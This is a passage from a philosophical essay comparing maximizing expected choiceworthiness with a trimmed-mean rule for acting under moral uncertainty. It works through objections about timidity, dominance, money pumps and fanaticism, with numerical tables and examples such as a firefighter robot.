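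MEC is reckless about credences, because theories with tiny credences can take over its ranking. The trimmed mean ranks actions by a numerical score, so it is transitive. It is also not reckless, because if theories with a combined credence of at most k give an action a huge number and all the others give it 0, the action's score is 0. Since the trimmed mean is transitive and not reckless, it must be timid.

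The rule is timid mainly at the cut-off. Suppose k is 0.1. A theory with a credence of 0.11 gives action a the value 10, and all other theories give it 0. A theory with a credence of 0.10 gives action b the value 10¹⁰⁰, and all others give it 0. Under exact trimming, a scores 0.125 and b scores 0, so the rule chooses a. It would still choose a if the 10 were 0.001 and the 10¹⁰⁰ had a million more zeros. Whole-theory trimming also chooses a.

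Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity and consider it stranger than other kinds of timidity, and even less acceptable when the outcomes are bad. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.11 assigns −10 to one action, a theory with a credence of 0.10 assigns −10¹⁰⁰ to another, and all other values are zero. The trimmed mean then recommends the second action, which has a 10% chance of being an unimaginable wrong, over the first, which has an 11% chance of being a minor one.

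Timidity also doesn't rule out all long shots. Under tail discounting with a threshold of 0.1, the dying person accepts the devil's first 2,301 offers and refuses the next, ending up with a 90% chance of getting nothing. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots and no others. They mention that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. That may suit a person who reflects on her own choices, but a robot's program needs an exact threshold.

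Another of their arguments has an especially awkward counterpart for moral theories. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the other 1%. The modification seems clearly worthwhile. Each further modification keeps the failure rate at 1%, but the machine saves ten times as many people when it works and one fewer when it fails. After a thousand modifications, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and no one when it fails, and the chance of winning and having it work is 9.9%. A theory that is timid at this point prefers the original machine, so it must reject at least one of the modifications.

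With slightly different numbers, the trimmed mean rejects the very first one.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger theory | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Smaller theory | 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 |
| All others | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 0.1, exact trimming removes 0.10 of the credence from the top of each list. For b, this removes the whole of the larger theory and leaves only the smaller theory's 999 above the zeros. Action a wins by 1.25 to 1.249, and whole-theory trimming also picks a. Under MEC, b wins by 1,001 to 101. It is hard to see what could justify letting the smaller theory decide when the larger one has a hundred times as much credence and 9,000 times as much at stake.

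### Doom, dominance and money pumps

Baker lists three philosophers' objections to ignoring small probabilities and believes they also apply to tail discounting. The simplest, from Yoaav Isaacs, is that if we ignore small probabilities, a gamble that almost certainly yields a penny but carries a tiny chance of doom counts as a sure penny. The same happens with moral theories, since eating meat is acceptable under the trimmed mean despite a credence of 0.08 that it is gravely wrong.

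The second group of objections comes from Kosonen, who looks for a version of discounting that respects dominance. Dominance requires preferring one gamble to another if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Her example has four states and a threshold of 0.03.

| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
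| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Gamble B is never worse than gamble A and sometimes better. But a rule that drops every outcome with a probability below 0.03 drops the $100 outcome from both gambles. A is then worth 0.50 × 10 / 0.99 = 5.05 and B is worth 0.49 × 10 / 0.98 = 5, so the rule ranks A higher. If the four states are moral theories, whole-theory trimming with k = 0.03 gives the same scores, provided it treats equal evaluations as a block. This is another case in which whole-theory trimming mishandles an action that no theory objects to. Tail discounting and exact trimming value both options at about 5.1, and the tie-breaker then selects B.

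Exact trimming therefore avoids the dominance objection but not another. Kosonen compares a certainty of nothing with an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. Any sensible rule prefers nothing, and so does tail discounting. Suppose there is only a 2% chance of facing this choice, and otherwise one gets $1. Planning to take nothing then gives a 98% chance of $1, while planning to gamble gives a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. With a threshold of 1%, tail discounting ignores the loss. It therefore prefers the plan to gamble, which it values at $1, to the cautious plan, which it values at about $0.99.

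A person who follows the rule will therefore favor gambling while she doesn't know whether she will face the choice, but will refuse to gamble if she does face it. Someone can exploit this by selling her a commitment to gamble. She buys it because she foresees that she would otherwise change her mind, so she pays for a plan she could have carried out for free. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and many think that being vulnerable to one is a sign of irrationality.

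With moral theories, the counterpart of the 2% chance is the discovery that a theory is false. Let k be 0.1.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main theory | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict theory | 0.10 | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Lenient theory | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Under exact trimming, a scores 0.875 and b scores 1, so the person prefers b. If she then hears an argument that refutes the main theory, the strict and lenient theories will have credences of 0.5 each. Action a will then score 0 and b −499,999.5, so she will prefer a. The choice makes no difference if the main theory is true, and she will want a if it is false. Yet before she finds out, she prefers b, and would accept a loss of 0.1 points under every theory to commit herself to it, because b would still score 0.9 against 0.875 for a. She would also have a reason to avoid the argument until she has acted. The preference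 reverses in the same way under whole-theory trimming, but under MEC a scores higher both before and after.

Kosonen considers the reply that such a person should be resolute, which means making the best plan and keeping to it. In this case, a resolute person would have to do b even after the main theory has been refuted. Half of her credence would then be in a theory that rates b a million points worse than a, and the other half in a theory that rates b one point better than a. Kosonen rejects the corresponding advice for gambles as untenable, and the advice is no more defensible when applied to moral theories.

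Exploitation seems unlikely, since hardly anyone sells commitments to people whose moral credences are about to change. The change in the rule's verdict matters more, because a person who reflects on ethics expects her credences to change, and a public machine's credences will change with public opinion. A rule that recommends b today but rates it as disastrous after a foreseeable change in credences is a poor basis for long-term plans.

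### Fanaticism in the middle of the list

The third objection on Baker's list, from Pietro Cibinel, is that discounting small probabilities either fails to prevent fanaticism or leads to cyclical preferences. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) proves a general result of this kind, and the proof is easy to restate for moral theories.

Suppose ten theories each have a credence of 0.1, and all of them give the first action a score of 11. One theory gives the second action 1 and the other nine give it 12. Two theories give the third action 2 and the other eight give it 13. Each later action scores 10 points lower than the one before it on one new theory and 1 point higher on the other nine. After ten steps, all the theories give the last action 10, one point less than they gave the first. A rule that always followed the nine theories whose scores rise would rank each action above the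 one before it, but it would also have to rank the first action above the last because all ten theories do.

Exact trimming with k = 0.1 gives the first three actions trimmed means of 11, 12 and 11.625. It therefore recommends the first step but not the second, although nine theories favour the second step by the same margin. Exact trimming avoids the circle only because a single theory with a tenth of the credence outweighs the rest.

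Tarsney concludes that tail discounting restrains fanaticism only at the ends of the list. Someone following the rule may ignore the risk of human extinction if its probability is near zero, but if it is one half, they will sacrifice as much as expected value theory recommends to reduce it by a minute amount. He thinks nearly every practical case is like the second. A voter's candidate, for instance, usually has a middling chance of winning, which one vote changes very slightly.

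Among moral theories, exact trimming can be even more fanatical than MEC.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of theories | 0.50 | 91 | 90 |
| Second group of theories | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| Small theory | 0.01 | 1 | 90 |
| MEC | | 46 | 45.9 |
| Exact trimming, k = 0.1 | | 46 | 46.125 |

Theories with 99% of the credence favour a by one point, and the small theory, with the other 1%, favours b by 89. MEC chooses a, because the small theory's stakes are not quite high enough. Exact trimming removes a fifth of the credence, all of it from the two large groups, and scales up the rest. The small theory's evaluations lie in the part that survives or determine where that part divides, so its influence grows by a quarter and b wins. Someone who adopts exact trimming to keep a 1% theory from deciding would therefore choose b here because of that theory, when MEC would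 have chosen a.

For any two actions, we could instead subtract each theory's evaluation of one from its evaluation of the other, then trim the differences. Kosonen describes a similar variant of tail discounting. One attraction is that only differences matter, so the rule no longer requires comparisons of levels between theories. It also makes a win in the last table, because the small theory's difference of 89 is at the end of the list and is trimmed. In the case of the generous and austere theories, a wins too, because both favour it by one point and the extreme theory's difference of two million is trimmed.

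But this variant runs into the other side of Cibinel's dilemma. The following numbers adapt one of Kosonen's examples, again with k = 0.1.

| | Credence | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Second theory | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Third theory | 0.80 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

After trimming, a beats b by 115 points, b beats c by 9, and c beats a by 0.875. So whichever action a person chooses, the rule ranks another above it. Trimming each action's list separately gives values of 125, 10 and 1, which do put the actions in order.

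### The case for accepting fanaticism

If every way of avoiding fanaticism has such drawbacks, perhaps one should accept it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for accepting it when ranking gambles, because people who reject it must decline attractive trade-offs, and must either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings also depend on remote events that nobody can affect, and they often fail to rank gambles as they know they would if they learned more.

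The trimmed mean has most of these faults. Someone who follows it turns down the improvement to the raffle machine and treats a credence of 0.11 very differently from one of 0.10. If the person about to find out whether the main theory is true uses the trimmed mean, she does not rank a and b the way she knows she would afterwards.

Exact trimming depends on remote events because it depends on levels. In the example with the generous and austere theories, lowering both of the generous theory's numbers by 100 changes exact trimming's choice from b to a. If that theory adds up all the happiness in history, discovering that the ancient Egyptians were much less happy than everyone thought could cause this change, although the discovery has nothing to do with either action. Measuring each theory's evaluations from a baseline, such as doing nothing, could avoid this. But the choice of baseline would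 then affect the ranking, and it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing, for example for a robot in a burning building.

Wilkinson also questions the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If ignoring a 1% risk is a mistake, a cut-off of 0.1 leads to a similar mistake about moral risks ten times as large.

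Fanaticism has problems of its own, however, and the trimmed mean avoids some of them. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than every prize it can deliver. They show that every reckless theory must either accept gambles like this or give up an even more basic principle of dominance. The same can happen with moral theories. If a person has credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in theories that give an action values of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the action's expected choiceworthiness is infinite, though every theory gives it a finite value. Exact trimming with k = 0.1 gives it a score of 4. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks, as MacAskill and colleagues do, that every multiple of a moral theory is a separate theory, because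 she may then have credence in an endless list of theories with ever higher stakes.

Despite his title, Tarsney prefers a middle position to fanaticism. On this view, a rational person may have no settled preference between a sure improvement and a tiny chance of something vastly better. She may choose either, but must keep her later choices consistent with it. If offered the ten steps in turn, she could accept nine but would then have to refuse the tenth, because it would leave her with something worse than she started with. A morally uncertain person could take the same attitude when the only theory opposing an action has vast stakes but very little credence. This seems more honest than a precise cut-off, since few people could defend a k of 0.1 over 0.09. It is less useful for a machine, because its designers want to know in advance what it will do.

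### Tiny chances within a theory

The trimmed mean removes credence in theories but does not change how each theory handles factual uncertainty. This matters in Wilkinson's main example, where a donor can either spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or give the money to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of making an enormous number of blissful lives possible.

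Suppose the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the number of lives is 10¹¹⁰. Total utilitarianism then values the research at an expected 10¹⁰ lives. Suppose also that the donor has a credence of 0.30 in this theory, and that every other theory assigns 1 to the malaria charity and 0 to the research. With k = 0.1, the charity scores 1 and the research scores 2.5 billion. The donor funds the research because trimming removes only part of the credence in total utilitarianism, and the value that theory assigns to the research already includes the tiny chance of success.

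Beckstead and Thomas prove a stronger result about people who do not trim. Suppose a person ranks gambles by expected utility, as do all the theories she takes seriously, and she follows these theories whenever none of them disagrees. Then any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. The trimmed mean avoids this conclusion because it does not rank gambles by expected utility, but only when the reckless theories have little credence. Total utilitarianism is not a fringe view, so many people will have more than k credence in it.

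One could trim both kinds of uncertainty together by listing every combination of a theory and an outcome, weighted by credence times probability. The success of the research would then have a weight of 0.3 in 10¹⁰⁰ and drop out. But an 8% chance of hitting a pedestrian would also drop out, even if every theory agreed that hitting one would be terrible. A rule for both kinds of uncertainty would need a much lower cut-off.

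### How small is small?

Philosophers who want to ignore small probabilities mean ones far below 0.1. Kosonen reports three proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, and Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, sets his at about one in two quadrillion. Pruss has "no doubt" that the threshold is below one in a hundred. A cut-off of 0.1 is a thousand times Buffon's figure and 200 trillion times Monton's.

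At Buffon's level, whole-theory trimming would make no difference to the firefighter robot. In a city of a million, the trimming could ignore at most 100 people, so the 112 deontologists who can direct the robot under MEC could still do so. Exact trimming would raise the number needed to 212. Protection against minorities of several percent requires a cut-off of several percent, and the thought that nobody should worry about one chance in a quadrillion does not support a cut-off that large. The better argument for a large k concerns legitimacy. It applies when credences are shares of a society, and it has no counterpart in the debate about gambles.

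Ignoring a moral theory is safer in one respect than ignoring a risk, because small risks add up over time. A driver who ignores an 8% chance of an accident on each of ten independent trips has a 57% chance of at least one accident, which is an objection to ignoring small risks. Pruss answers it by trimming whole policies instead of single choices, so that a risk taken often enough no longer counts as small. Whether a moral theory is true does not change from meal to meal, so a credence of 0.08 that eating meat is wrong is still 0.08 after a thousand meals. The objection therefore fails for moral theories, but Pruss's remedy does not work for them either. Even when a person considers a lifetime of eating meat as a single policy, the theory that it is wrong still has a credence of 0.08 and is ignored, although a thousand times as much is at stake as in one meal.

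### Doubts about the rule itself

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true may well be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. Baker raises this problem for the rule that averages bounded utilities, and it is just as serious for the trimmed mean.

A fanatical theory can still decide the choice when a person is unsure which rule to use. In the earlier example, a person gives such a theory a credence of 0.00001. If that theory now gives action b a score of a billion, the trimmed mean gives a 10 and b 5, while MEC gives a 10 and b about 10,005. If she is 99% confident in the trimmed mean and 1% confident in MEC, she might average the scores from the two rules. Action a then gets 10 and action b gets 105, so b wins. With high enough stakes in the fanatical theory, b would win at any nonzero credence in MEC.

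She could trim again at this level. With k = 0.1, trimming removes MEC if her credence in it is 0.01, and option a wins. But MEC is the most influential rule in the field, and a reasonable person might give it 0.20. Exact trimming then removes only half of that credence from the top of the list for option b, which scores 1,255. Even if trimming had worked, she could be unsure whether to trim at the second level, and the same doubt could arise at each level above it.

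This argument assumes that scores under different rules measure the same thing, which is doubtful. MEC's 10,005 and the trimmed mean's 5 are both averages, the first over all her credence and the second over part of it, but that does not show that a point represents equally strong reasons under both rules. Baker does not claim to know how to settle such conflicts. He objects that anyone who simply follows the less fanatical rule has decided to ignore the other one, and must justify doing so.

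One could argue that no higher-order rule exists. On this view, which Baker calls hard externalism about decision theory, a person ought to act on the correct decision theory even if she does not know which one that is. This stops the regress at the first step, but a critic can ask why it should not stop earlier. If uncertainty about decision theory makes no difference to what a person ought to do, perhaps moral uncertainty makes none either, and she should simply follow the true moral theory. The defender therefore has to explain why ignorance matters in ethics but not in decision theory. Baker suggests treating the choice under moral uncertainty as a question of rationality rather than morality, and leaves open whether this would work.

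The difficulty is more practical for a public machine, whose designers have to install some rule. A legislature can choose that rule by vote, without averaging the scores that the candidate rules would produce. Members who favour MEC would lose the vote if they were a minority, however much they believed was at stake.
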